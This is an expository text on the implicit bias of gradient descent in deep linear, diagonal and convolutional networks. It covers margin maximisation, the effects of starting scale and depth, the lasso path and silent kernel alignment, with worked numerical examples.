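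The loss must start no higher than it would be at β = 0, and the starting gradient must not be zero. Setting W_1 to zero and choosing other layers with a non-zero product satisfies both conditions. Without them, training can fail even on one example. Suppose the network abx is trained with the exponential loss on x = 1 with label +1, starting from a = 1 and b = −1. The equations for a and b are symmetric, so b = −a throughout training. The output −a² never becomes positive, and both weights shrink towards zero, where the loss is 1 and the gradient vanishes.

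Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues had derived the same limit for the exponential loss in 2018, but they assumed that the loss goes to zero and that the gradients converge in direction. Both assumptions concern the outcome of training, and the second is hard to check in advance. Ji and Telgarsky replaced them with conditions on the data and the starting weights.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020) later removed the condition on the support vectors as well. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, they proved that the weights of a broad class of homogeneous networks converge in direction, and applied this to linear networks. The proof assumes that the total loss starts below the loss of a single example at output zero, which means that every example is already on the correct side. For linear networks, the 2018 theorem guarantees that the loss eventually falls below this threshold, so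 the 2020 result applies from then on.

The 2018 paper also extends both theorems from gradient flow to gradient descent on the logistic loss, but the step size must shrink as the weights grow. For inputs of length at most 1 and layer norms of up to 10, the bound on the step size is 0.4 in a one-layer model and 2.5 × 10^(−8) in a four-layer network. The paper proves no rate of convergence and lists constant step sizes as an open problem.

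### The same limit in parameter space

β can have the largest margin without the weights having the largest normalised margin, as the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) showed earlier. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) proved in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient flow on a fully connected linear network maximises both margins once the loss is low enough. The direction of the weights converges to a global optimum, not just a KKT point, of the parameter-space problem, which minimises |θ|² under the margin constraints.

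By the conservation law, all layers have the same norm in the limit. We scale the limit so that the smallest margin is 1, and call this common norm C. Because the layers are aligned and have rank one, β has length C^L. This is the smallest length that meets the constraints, since β has the maximum-margin direction. Any other weights that meet the constraints therefore give a β of length at least C^L. The length of β never exceeds the product of the layer norms, so for these weights that product is also at least C^L. The sum of squares of L numbers with a given product is smallest when they are all equal, so the squared norm of the other weights is at least LC², which is the value in the limit.

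In the three-point example, the support vector machine solution was (0.5, 1), with length 1.12. A two-layer network implements it with the smallest total squared norm, 2.24, when the layers are aligned and each has squared norm 1.12. Layers with norms 2 and 0.56 could compute the same function, but their squared norms would add up to 4.31. This guarantee can fail for ReLU networks and for linear networks with diagonal or convolutional layers.

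### Experiments on synthetic data and AlexNet

Ji and Telgarsky checked the theorems on small synthetic datasets. A four-layer and a one-layer linear network converged to the same boundary. In all four layers of the deeper network, the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm approached 1. In a three-layer network trained on two well-separated circles of points, each successive layer flattened the data further towards a single line.

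Ji and Telgarsky also trained AlexNet, a convolutional network with ReLU activations and max-pooling, on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, and measured the same ratio in its last three layers, which are fully connected. The weight matrices were 1024 by 4096, 4096 by 4096 and 4096 by 10. The smallest possible ratios for these shapes are 0.03, 0.016 and 0.32, which occur when all singular values are equal. The measured ratios were much larger, both with standard starting weights and with random ones scaled to give each layer a norm of 4. They called this alignment "in a reduced form" and described the experiment as preliminary.

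It is limited evidence for the linear mechanism. The lower bound is easy to exceed, since a random 4096 by 4096 matrix already has a ratio of about 0.03, twice the minimum. The ratio also measures only how close each matrix is to rank one, not whether the singular vectors of neighbouring layers match. And with ten outputs, even the linear theory no longer requires the matrices to be rank one.

### What depth changes along the way

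For balanced layers, β obeys an equation of its own. Menon and Yu state it for any number of outputs, and for a single output it reduces to

dβ/dt = −|β|^(2−2/L) [g + (L − 1)(g·b)b],

where b = β/|β| is the current direction. With L = 1 this is ordinary gradient flow. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) treats the bracket as a preconditioner, a matrix that reshapes the gradient, and also defines how far unbalanced layers depart from it.

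The factor in front slows training while |β| is small. The network abx took 4.6 units of time to reach an output of one half from weights of 0.01. With a third weight, also starting at 0.01, it takes about 99. Once |β| is large, the factor speeds training up, but on separable data the gain is only logarithmic. There |β| still grows roughly like log t, so the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) instead of 1/t, and the direction of β still converges very slowly.

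The bracketed factor makes β respond L times as strongly along its current direction as perpendicular to it, so depth favours lengthening β over turning it. If β = (1, 0) and the negative gradient is (1, 1), a one-layer model moves β in the direction (1, 1), while a balanced four-layer network moves it in the direction (4, 1).

Depth also limits the step size. For squared loss and aligned layers, *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) calculates that gradient descent is stable near a balanced solution with singular value s only if the step size is below 2/(L s^(2−2/L)), where L is the number of layers. For s = 10, the limit is 2 with one layer, 0.1 with two and 0.03 with three.

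### Finite steps and weight decay

The conservation law is exact only for gradient flow. In the network abx with x = 1 and target 1, one step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²(1 − ab)². When the error 1 − ab is 1, a step of size 0.1 shrinks the imbalance by 1%. The imbalance stops shrinking once the network fits the example. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) proves that layers that share their singular vectors can also stay exactly balanced under finite steps, because equal singular values then receive equal updates.

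The law still describes training with random batches fairly well. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* tracked balance in networks with two and four layers. When training started from unbalanced random weights, the differences between layers hardly changed but became smaller relative to the layers' size, as in the example with norms of 100 and 103.

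Weight decay, which shrinks all weights at a rate λ, makes the imbalance a² − b² decay to zero like exp(−2λt) under gradient flow. At any stationary point, λW_k = −∂R/∂W_k for every layer, and substituting this into the derivation of the conservation law gives W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1) = W_k W_k^T. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) uses this simpler argument to show that the layers have rank one and equal norms at such points, without assuming that the weights grow without limit or start small.

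Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, treat the conserved difference as a memory of the starting weights. They showed that stochastic gradient descent erases it at a rate proportional to η², while adaptive methods such as Adam can erase it at a rate proportional to η. They then looked for a similar memory in ResNet-9, a nonlinear image classifier, on CIFAR-10. With a low learning rate and batches of 128, changing the scale of the starting weights altered test accuracy by 26.5 percentage points under stochastic gradient descent, although every run fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made almost no difference. The spread was 4.3 points with Adam, and zero with a standard recipe of larger steps, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. This ordering matches the linear calculation, though Das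 and colleagues offer that calculation as an organising principle for nonlinear networks, not a theorem about them.

### Several outputs

With several outputs, depth can change the final solution. Balanced layers all have singular values σ_i^(1/L), where the σ_i are those of their product, so the squared norm of all the weights together is

L Σ_i σ_i^(2/L).

A network with one output has only one non-zero σ, which is |β|, so the shortest β needs the smallest weights at every depth. With several outputs, depth can change which matrix needs smaller weights. At depth one, the sum of squared weights is 2 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 1, and 4 for a matrix whose only non-zero singular value is 2. At depth four, the smallest possible sums are 8 and 5.7, so the rank-one matrix now needs smaller weights.

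Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied how depth affects classifiers with orthogonal inputs, trained by gradient flow on cross-entropy without regularization. With two layers, the global optimum of the margin problem is neural collapse, in which the outputs for different classes point in directions as far apart as possible. They proved that neural collapse is no longer the global optimum with three layers and at least six classes, or with four or more layers and at least four classes. It remains a local optimum, so training can still end there.

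Low-rank solutions put the classes at narrower angles but produce larger outputs from weights of the same size. With ten classes and four layers, a rank-two solution with equal singular values gives outputs 9.5 times as large as those of the neural collapse solution, which has rank nine. Early training can reinforce the bias toward low rank, because larger singular values grow proportionally faster in networks with more than two layers. Large width counteracts this by making the singular values nearly equal at the start.

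Garrod and colleagues also added a stack of fully connected ReLU layers to the end of ResNet-20, a convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The average class outputs had lower effective rank when the stack was deeper, especially on MNIST, and generally had higher rank when it was wider. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, those with lower rank tended to be less accurate on new data, but there were clear exceptions.

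## How do wiring, starting scale and training time change the margin that is favoured?

With a single output, a fully connected linear network ends at the same classifier at every depth. This changes when some connections are missing or share a weight, even if the network can still represent every linear function. In a diagonal network, for example, each unit feeds only the unit in the same position in the next layer. With two layers it computes f(x) = Σ_i u_i v_i x_i, so β_i = u_i v_i. A convolutional layer applies one list of weights, the filter, at every position of its input.

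Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, compared these architectures on separable data with the exponential loss. In every case β must give each example a margin of at least 1, but the wiring determines which measure of size gradient descent keeps small:

- In fully connected networks it is the l2 norm, the Euclidean length of β.
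- In diagonal networks with L layers it is the l_(2/L) norm, (Σ_i |β_i|^(2/L))^(L/2). For L = 2 this is the l1 norm, the sum of absolute values. For L > 2 it is only a quasi-norm, because it violates the triangle inequality.
- In convolutional networks whose filters are as wide as the input, it is the same l_(2/L) norm, applied to the Fourier coefficients of β.

### One example, three classifiers

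As before, z is the input multiplied by its label. For a single training example with z = (2, 1), the margin constraint is 2β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1.

| Two-layer network | Quantity minimised | Solution β | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Euclidean length | (0.4, 0.2) | (2, 1) |
| Diagonal | Sum of absolute values | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Convolutional | Sum of absolute Fourier coefficients | (0.33, 0.33) | (1, 1) |

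A unit of β₁ adds twice as much margin as a unit of β₂, so the solution with the smallest l1 norm uses β₁ alone. The Euclidean norm penalises large entries more heavily, so minimising it spreads β over both entries. All three classifiers fit the training example, but for the new input (−1, 1.5), the convolutional network predicts +1 and the other two predict −1.

### From weights to norms

These norms come from the margin problem in parameter space, which looks for the smallest sum of squared weights. In a two-layer diagonal network, the weights for coordinate i satisfy

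u_i² + v_i² = (|u_i| − |v_i|)² + 2|u_i v_i| ≥ 2|β_i|,

with equality when |u_i| = |v_i|. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces β is therefore 2 Σ_i |β_i|, and minimising it means minimising the l1 norm. With L layers, the same argument gives L Σ_i |β_i|^(2/L). For a fully connected network, as before, the smallest sum is L|β|^(2/L).

In the example, the two-layer diagonal network needs a sum of squared weights of at least 1 to represent (0.5, 0) and 1.2 to represent (0.4, 0.2). The fully connected network also needs 1 for (0.5, 0) but only 0.89 for (0.4, 0.2), because one hidden unit can combine both inputs.

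In the convolutional network, a layer with filter (a, b) turns (x₁, x₂) into (ax₁ + bx₂, bx₁ + ax₂), up to a constant factor. This multiplies the sum x₁ + x₂ by a + b and the difference x₁ − x₂ by a − b. The sum and difference are the Fourier coefficients of a two-entry input, so the network is diagonal in these coordinates. For z, the sum is 3 and the difference is 1. The solution with the smallest network weights uses only the sum, which gives β₁ = β₂. For longer inputs, the Fourier coefficients measure waves of different frequencies, and training favours a β built from few of these waves.

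More layers lower the exponent 2/L and strengthen the preference for sparse solutions, but they also make the problem non-convex. With three diagonal layers, both (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) are local minima in the example, although the first needs a sum of squared weights of 1.9 and the second needs 3. The starting weights can decide between them. Suppose the weights for coordinate i have the same value u_i in all three layers. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss,

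du_i/dt = r z_i u_i², where r = exp(−z·β).

Then 1/u_i falls at the rate r z_i, and u_i becomes infinite when the accumulated value of r reaches 1/(z_i u_i(0)). From u = (1, 1), these thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so u_1 becomes infinite first and β turns towards (1, 0). From u = (1, 3), they are 0.5 and 0.33, so β turns towards (0, 1) instead. With two layers, the equation is du_i/dt = r z_i u_i. Both weights then grow exponentially, and the first eventually overtakes the second from any positive starting values.

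### A common account of the three architectures

Gunasekar and colleagues assumed that the loss tends to zero and that the weights and the gradient with respect to β converge in direction. For convolutional networks they also assumed that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge. For networks with more than two layers, their theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the l_(2/L) problem, such as either of the two local minima above. The theorem does not cover filters narrower than the input, which are the norm in practice.

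Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, replaced the separate arguments with a general one. They describe a network by a data tensor, an array of numbers that depends linearly on the input. The output is a sum of products, each multiplying one entry of the tensor by one weight from every layer. For some architectures, a fixed change of coordinates in each layer makes the network diagonal, acting on a transformed input Sx. For diagonal networks S is the identity, and for full-width convolutions it is the Fourier transform up to scale. Because the change of coordinates preserves lengths, gradient flow is the same in the new coordinates, and it approaches a stationary point of the l_(2/L) margin problem for the transformed data. In principle, one could therefore choose the wiring to get a predictor that is sparse after a particular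 transformation.

Yun and colleagues also proved that the loss tends to zero, provided that in the new coordinates every weight in one layer starts smaller in magnitude than its counterparts in all the other layers. Setting one layer to zero and drawing the rest at random satisfies this condition with probability 1. They still had to assume that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction. In the version presented at ICLR 2021, they claimed that this assumption was unnecessary, but they later found an error in the proof and restored it. For two layers and a single training example they need no convergence assumption, even with narrow filters, so the diagonal and convolutional rows of the table are better established than the general theorem.

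### A diagonal network that misses the optimum

If the condition on the starting weights fails, training can miss the solution with the smallest l1 norm. Suppose both layers of the diagonal network start at (0, 1), so u₁ = v₁ = 0. The gradient for each of these weights is proportional to the other weight, so both stay at zero and β grows along (0, 1). Scaled to margin 1, β has an l1 norm of 1, twice the optimum.

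Vardi and colleagues used this example, with the coordinates in the opposite order, to show that gradient flow can converge to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum. The limit u = v = (0, 1) satisfies the KKT conditions because changing u₁ or v₁ alone leaves their product at zero. But raising both to √(ε/2) and lowering u₂ and v₂ to √(1 − ε) keeps the margin at 1 and reduces the sum of squared weights from 2 to 2 − ε.

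They also proved that a two-layer linear network without shared weights reaches a global optimum if no hidden unit vanishes in the limit. This condition is restrictive for diagonal networks, since a hidden unit vanishes whenever β_i = 0. It excludes sparse solutions such as (0.5, 0), which an l1 norm tends to favour. With three or more layers, the guarantee fails even if no unit vanishes. If z = (1, 1) and every weight starts at 1, symmetry keeps β₁ = β₂, although making them slightly unequal would reduce the sum of squared weights. Linear networks of any wiring and depth are still optimal within each layer. Once all the training examples are correctly classified, gradient flow converges to weights whose norm cannot be reduced by changing a single layer without violating a margin constraint.

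Vardi and colleagues chose these starting points by hand and did not estimate how often random ones would lead to the same failure. In the first example, training eventually escapes the failure from any non-zero u₁ = v₁. But if both start at 0.001, β₁ catches up with β₂ only when the margin reaches three million and the loss is e^(−3,000,000).

### Starting scale in regression

With squared loss the weights stay finite, so their starting scale affects the final solution. Woodworth and colleagues analysed this effect in a diagonal network where β_i = u_i² − v_i² and every weight starts at α. The subtraction lets β start at zero and take either sign.

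For the example z = (2, 1), gradient flow has an exact solution. Let r be the rate at which the loss falls as the output rises. Then

du_i/dt = 2r z_i u_i and dv_i/dt = −2r z_i v_i,

so u_i grows exponentially while v_i shrinks. If s is four times the accumulated value of r,

β = 2α² (sinh 2s, sinh s) and β₁/β₂ = 2 cosh s,

where sinh s = (e^s − e^(−s))/2 and cosh s = (e^s + e^(−s))/2. The ratio starts at 2, the direction of the shortest solution, and grows without limit as s does, towards the l1 solution. The loss function affects only how fast s increases and where it stops.

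With squared loss and a target of 1, training stops when 2β₁ + β₂ = 1. With α = 10, β grows very little relative to α², so s stays near zero and training ends at β = (0.40, 0.20). It ends at (0.467, 0.067) with α = 0.1 and at (0.496, 0.007) with α = 0.01.

For any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues showed that the solution minimises Σ_i q(β_i/α²) among all β that fit the data, where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

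For small z this function is close to z²/4, which gives the l2 norm. For large z it grows like |z| log|z|, which gives the l1 norm only as α tends to zero. To guarantee an l1 norm within a fraction ε of the smallest possible, the theorem requires an α exponentially small in 1/ε, whereas the corresponding guarantee for the l2 norm requires only a polynomially large α. The l1 condition can be much stricter than necessary. In the example, it requires α below e^(−400) to come within 1% of the smallest l1 norm, but α = 0.01 is enough.

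The difference matters when the true β has few non-zero entries. If r of its d entries are non-zero, the l1 solution generalises well from a number of examples proportional to r log d, but the l2 solution needs a number proportional to d.

### Training time and step size in regression

Stopping early also affects which solution the network reaches. The lasso, a standard sparse regression method, adds a penalty on the l1 norm to the squared loss. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, showed that a two-layer diagonal network with a tiny starting β, of size ε, approximately traces the lasso solutions as it trains. At training time t, the corresponding lasso penalty is 1/s, where s = 2t/log(1/ε) and is unrelated to the s above.

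In the example, β stays near zero until s = 0.5 and then jumps to (0.5, 0). At any later s, its average up to that time is therefore (0.5 − 1/(4s), 0), which is the lasso solution with penalty 1/s. The match holds for this average, not for β itself, and Berthier proved it exact only for problems where s times each lasso coefficient never reverses direction as s grows. Of 1,000 random problems with four unknowns and three examples, 76% met this condition. In the cases he plotted, including some that did not meet it, the lasso objective was within 4% of its minimum.

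With more than two layers, the relative sizes of the starting weights matter even when all of them are tiny. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* that training then minimises a weighted l1 norm. They interpret each coefficient in this norm as the distance a coordinate has to travel to leave the neighbourhood of zero. Each coordinate moves at a speed set by its correlation with the target, and the first to leave starts to fit the data. If three nearly equal layers start close to a tiny multiple of (1, 3), the coefficient of |β₂| is a third of that of |β₁|. In the example, (0, 1) then has a smaller weighted norm than (0.5, 0), so the starting weights reverse the choice just as they did in classification.

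The results above concern gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the weighted l1 result to finite steps and random batches at any depth. Finite steps act like a change in the starting weights, and the resulting error is at most proportional to the step size. An earlier analysis needed exponentially small steps.

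A larger step size can make the solution either sparser or denser. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) separates two effects in two-layer networks. The "gain" reduces the effective starting scale most in coordinates with large gradients. These are often the coordinates that are nonzero in the sparse solution, and at a smaller scale they are penalised more heavily, so the gain tends to produce denser solutions. The "drift" adds a preference for a particular direction, which can reinforce or counteract the gain. It builds up early, while gradients keep their sign, and largely cancels once training oscillates, whereas the gain continues to accumulate. In one small problem, a step size of 0.3 gave a sparser solution than 0.4, at which training reached the edge of stability. The paper also modifies gradient descent to redistribute the gain, which recovered sparse solutions in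 cases where the ordinary method failed.

### Starting scale and training time in classification

With the exponential loss, the two-layer network in the example approaches the l1 direction from every starting scale α, because s keeps growing. But the starting scale determines how far training must go before the network gets close to that direction.

The formula for β gives a margin of 2α²(2 sinh 2s + sinh s). A ratio β₁/β₂ of 7.5 corresponds to s ≈ 2, which requires a margin of about 116α².

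| α | β₁/β₂ when the loss is 10^(−10) | Margin at which β₁/β₂ = 7.5 | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 116 | about 10^(−50) |
| 10 | 2.0005 | 11,600 | about 10^(−5,000) |

With α = 10, the loss has to fall to e^(−11,600), but double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 10^(−324). At any loss a computer would normally reach, this network is practically indistinguishable from the l2 maximum-margin classifier, although it maximises the l1 margin in the limit.

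The tangent kernel explains the early behaviour. At the start it equals 8α² x·x', a multiple of the kernel of a one-layer model. If α is large, the weights need to change by only a small proportion to fit the data, so training is lazy. Training can stay lazy to the end with squared loss, but with exponential loss the weights keep growing, so for any fixed α the network eventually leaves the lazy regime.

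In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) worked out when this happens for diagonal networks with L layers. They let the starting scale α go to infinity and the final loss ε go to zero together, and compared ln(1/ε), which is close to the margin, with α^L.

- If ln(1/ε) grows more slowly than α^L, the network converges to the l2 maximum-margin direction.
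- If the two grow in proportion, the limit minimises Woodworth and colleagues' penalty (or its counterpart for deeper networks) under the margin constraints, with α^L/ln(1/ε) in place of α².
- If ln(1/ε) grows faster, the limit is the l1 maximum-margin direction.

The second and third results require that training points which are not support vectors in the limit keep margins clearly above the smallest margin late in training. The example with one training point meets this condition automatically, and its ratio β₁/β₂ depends only on the margin divided by α².

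For three or more layers, Moroshko and colleagues reconcile the third result with the l_(2/L) norm of Gunasekar and colleagues. They point out that when their condition holds, the l1 solution must also be a stationary point of the l_(2/L) problem. In three-layer simulations where the condition failed, networks with large α first approached the l2 solution, then stayed near the path towards the l1 solution for a while, and finally turned towards the l_(2/3) solution.

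They also measured how small the loss had to be for these changes to occur, on datasets of three points in three dimensions. With α = 100 and two layers, leaving the l2 solution required a loss of about 10^(−8,700), and getting close to the l1 solution required about 10^(−4,000,000). Even with α = 1, getting that close required a loss of 10^(−434). They could follow training this far only because they divided each gradient by the loss.

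A theorem about the limit can therefore be correct without describing any network trained in practice. At α = 1 and a loss of 10^(−10), the ratio of 3.5 in the table matches neither the l2 solution, where it is 2, nor the l1 solution, where it is infinite. Moroshko and colleagues also found in simulations that neither extreme described the classifier well at moderate scales and realistic accuracies. The slow shift from the l2 solution to the l1 solution could also improve accuracy on new data long after the training error reaches zero.

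Deeper networks get close to the limit at a smaller margin. With three layers and α = 1, the example reaches a ratio of 7.5 at a margin of 43 (a loss of about 10^(−19)), compared with 116 for two layers. With two layers, β₂ keeps growing, roughly like the square root of β₁, but with three it never exceeds 7.7α³. Starting from smaller weights also reduces the margin needed, as the table shows, but both changes lengthen the plateau at the start of training.

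## How does a linear network's kernel align with its task?

When a linear network starts from small weights, its tangent kernel aligns with the target during an initial plateau in which the loss hardly changes. The kernel is still small at this point, and afterwards it only grows in scale. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) called this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. Their analysis uses squared loss.

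### The kernel of a two-layer network

Take f(x) = a^T W x, with D inputs, N hidden units, first-layer weights W and second-layer weights a. The derivative of the output with respect to a is Wx, and its derivative with respect to the entry W_ij is a_i x_j. The inner products of these derivatives add up to

K(x, x') = x^T W^T W x' + |a|² x·x'.

The second term is a multiple of the one-layer kernel and weights all input directions equally. The first term can become stronger in some directions than in others.

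Let the target be y = sβ·x, where the unit vector β gives the direction of the task and s > 0 its strength. (The vector that the network itself implements, called β until now, is W^T a here.) Whitened data have equal variance in every direction that they span, and we set this variance to 1. If there are fewer examples than inputs, sβ stands for the shortest vector that fits them. The starting weights are random, with variance σ²/N in a and σ²/D in W, so σ sets their scale and |a|² starts near σ². Gradient flow on the average of ½(f(x) − y)² gives

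da/dt = W(sβ − W^T a) and dW/dt = a(sβ − W^T a)^T.

### Alignment first, learning later

While the weights are small, W^T a is negligible next to sβ. Writing w = Wβ for the hidden layer's response to the task direction, we get

da/dt = s w and dw/dt = s a.

The sum a + w therefore grows like e^(st) and the difference a − w shrinks like e^(−st). By time 2/s, their ratio has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so a and w have become nearly equal. The response of W to any direction perpendicular to β stays close to its small starting value. Once growth along β has outstripped these leftovers, W is close to aβ^T and the kernel is close to

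K(x, x') = |a|² x^T(ββ^T + I)x'.

The kernel is now twice as strong along β as in any other direction. Reaching this point takes a time of about 1/s, whatever σ is.

From then on, only the size of the kernel changes. Substituting W = aβ^T into the equation for a gives da/dt = (s − |a|²)a, so |a|² obeys the logistic equation of the two-weight network, with s in place of 1, and rises from about σ² to s. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the rise occurs at about (1/s) log(s/σ²). More precisely, with as many hidden units as inputs, the output reaches half its final size at (1/2s) log(2s/σ²), which is about half that time. For s = 1, the half-size time is 2.6 for σ = 0.1 and 5.0 for σ = 0.01.

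The table describes a wide network with s = 1, N = D and ten training points. Its values come from the approximate solution that Atanasov and colleagues derived for all of training.

| Time | Kernel alignment A | Loss remaining, σ = 0.1 | Loss remaining, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 93% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 62% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 11% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.01% | 23% |

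At time 2, alignment is almost complete in both cases. With σ = 0.01, the loss has fallen by only 0.5%, so the alignment is silent. With σ = 0.1, the loss has fallen by more than a third, so the alignment overlaps with the decrease in loss.

Atanasov and colleagues say they chose transparency over rigour in this derivation, but their formulas matched simulations on synthetic data and on whitened images of handwritten digits.

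### Why the final function is kernel regression

Kernel regression with a fixed kernel K fits the training labels y with a function of the form f(x) = Σ_j α_j K(x, x_j). Solving for the coefficients α_j gives f(x) = k(x)·K^(−1)y, where k(x) lists the values K(x, x_j) and the matrix K holds the values K(x_i, x_j) for all pairs of training inputs. A network trained in the lazy regime from zero output learns this function with its initial kernel as K. Silent alignment leads to the same formula with the final kernel K_∞.

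To see why, suppose that the kernel is g(t)K_∞ once it has aligned. The vector of training errors Δ = y − f then obeys

dΔ/dt = −g(t) K_∞ Δ.

The factor g(t) only changes the speed of training. If we measure time by h, the integral of g over training time, the equation becomes dΔ/dh = −K_∞Δ, and the errors are exp(−hK_∞)y. The output at a new input x changes at the rate k_∞(x)·Δ per unit of h. Integrating this rate from h = 0 to infinity gives the total change in the output, k_∞(x)·K_∞^(−1)y.

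The kernel has a different shape before it aligns, but it is so small at that stage that it barely changes the network's output. Atanasov and colleagues showed that the resulting error is at most proportional to σ^L for a network with L layers.

For linear networks, this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because kernel regression with the initial kernel gives the same function. With whitened data, every kernel during training is a multiple of x^T(cββ^T + I)x' for some c ≥ 0. Any vector that fits the training data equals sβ plus a part perpendicular to all the training inputs. Each of these kernels penalises the perpendicular part, so kernel regression sets it to zero and returns sβ. Comparing a trained network with its final kernel is a more demanding test for nonlinear networks, whose initial and final kernels generally give different predictions.

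The aligned kernel does matter when it is reused for another task. Suppose β = (1, 0) and we want to learn β·x again from one example, x = (1, 1) with label 1. The one-layer kernel x·x' gives the estimate (0.5, 0.5) for β. The aligned kernel x^T(4ββ^T + I)x' gives (0.83, 0.17), which is much closer to β. Atanasov and colleagues calculated the expected error for random inputs and found that a stronger ββ^T term always lowers this error when the new task equals the old one. The benefit depends on how correlated the two tasks are.

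### How depth strengthens alignment

From a small start, the layers of a deeper network are nearly balanced. Each matrix then has the form W_k = u r_(k+1) r_k^T, with the same size u in every layer and unit vectors r_k that match between neighbours. The derivative with respect to W_1 contributes u^(2L−2) x·x' to the kernel. Each of the other L − 1 layers receives its input only through r_1·x, and contributes u^(2L−2)(r_1·x)(r_1·x'). At the end of training r_1 = β and u^L = s, so

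K(x, x') = s^(2−2/L) x^T[(L − 1)ββ^T + I]x'.

This formula holds whether or not the data are whitened. With L = 1 it reduces to x·x'.

The alignment A follows directly if there are P whitened training points and P is at most the number of inputs. The inputs are then mutually orthogonal and equally long, so the kernel matrix of x·x' is a multiple of the identity. The term with ββ^T adds a multiple of yy^T, because β·x_i = y_i/s. Up to scale, the full matrix has eigenvalue L along the labels and eigenvalue 1 in the other P − 1 directions, which gives

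A = L/√(L² + P − 1).

For ten points, A is 0.32 with one layer, 0.55 with two and 0.86 with five. For a thousand points, five layers reach only 0.16, although the kernel is still five times as strong along the labels as elsewhere. (With more points than inputs, D takes the place of P in the formula.)

Alignment and learning are also less clearly separated in deeper networks. For L ≥ 3 and small weights, the size u of each layer obeys du/dt = s u^(L−1), so escaping the plateau takes about 1/((L − 2) s σ^(L−2)). For s = 1, reducing the initial size σ from 0.1 to 0.01 delays a two-layer network by 2.3 units of time, but it lengthens a three-layer network's plateau from about 10 units to about 100. The first layer's direction also turns more slowly. Its gradient is a product of L − 1 small layers, so the layer changes at a rate of about σ^(L−2) relative to its own size. Both times grow by the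 same power of 1/σ, so a smaller initialization does not separate alignment from learning as it does for two layers.

Atanasov and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units from several starting scales. At every scale, the first layer was still halfway aligned with β, as measured by a cosine, before the loss had halved. The evidence for silent alignment in deeper networks therefore comes from simulations as well as from the two-layer derivation.

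### Data that are not whitened

Let Σ be the matrix of average products of the inputs, which is the identity for whitened data. In general the early equations are

da/dt = sWΣβ and dW/dt = s a(Σβ)^T,

so the kernel first gains a term in the direction Σβ. The network must nevertheless end at sβ, which means that the first layer has to turn from Σβ to β later. It can do so only as the outputs grow and the remaining error changes direction, which is also when the loss falls. The alignment is then no longer silent.

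For example, suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1, and β points along (1, 1). The kernel first aligns with (4, 1), 31 degrees away from β. With variances of 100 and 1, the angle would be 44 degrees. A linear network still ends at the function given by kernel regression with its final kernel, K_∞, but only because that regression again gives the shortest vector that fits.

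The direction Σβ also appears after a single step of gradient descent in very wide networks. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, let the width go to infinity, with a scaling of weights and step size under which the hidden layers keep learning. They studied the feature kernel of each hidden layer, the inner product of its activations for two inputs. This is a different object from the tangent kernel, although the two are related. At the start, every layer's feature kernel on the n training points equals K_x, the matrix of products x_i·x_j/D. After one step of size η, the kernel of layer ℓ is

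K_x + (η² d_ℓ/n²) K_x yy^T K_x, where d_ℓ = 1² + 2² + ... + ℓ².

If the labels come from a linear target, the added term measures how much two inputs share the direction Σβ. It is 55 times as large in the fifth layer as in the first.

Bhandarkar and Hanin then used the new kernel for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the size of the function. The predictions were those of the original kernel multiplied by a single factor of at least 1, which was exactly 1 without the penalty. They proved that for inputs with equal variance in every direction, no step size makes the new kernel better than the original one with its best penalty, so alignment with the labels alone does not guarantee better predictions. The new kernel can do better if the inputs vary strongly in one direction and the target overlaps with that direction enough compared with the noise in the labels.

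### Several outputs and learning mode by mode

With several outputs, the target is a matrix. Its singular value decomposition splits it into modes, each of which connects one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength s_i. Saxe and colleagues solved the case in which the layers start with singular vectors that already match those of the target. The modes then do not interact. In a two-layer network with whitened inputs, a mode of final strength s has at time t the strength

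m(t) = s e^(2st)/(e^(2st) − 1 + s/m(0)).

This is an S-shaped curve, and stronger modes rise earlier and faster. A mode of strength 4 reaches half its final value at time 1.3, and a mode of strength 1 does so at time 4.6, if both start at 0.0001. The loss therefore falls in steps. *Neural networks* (2023) describes the same sequence for linear networks of any depth, which approximate the input-output correlations one singular value at a time.

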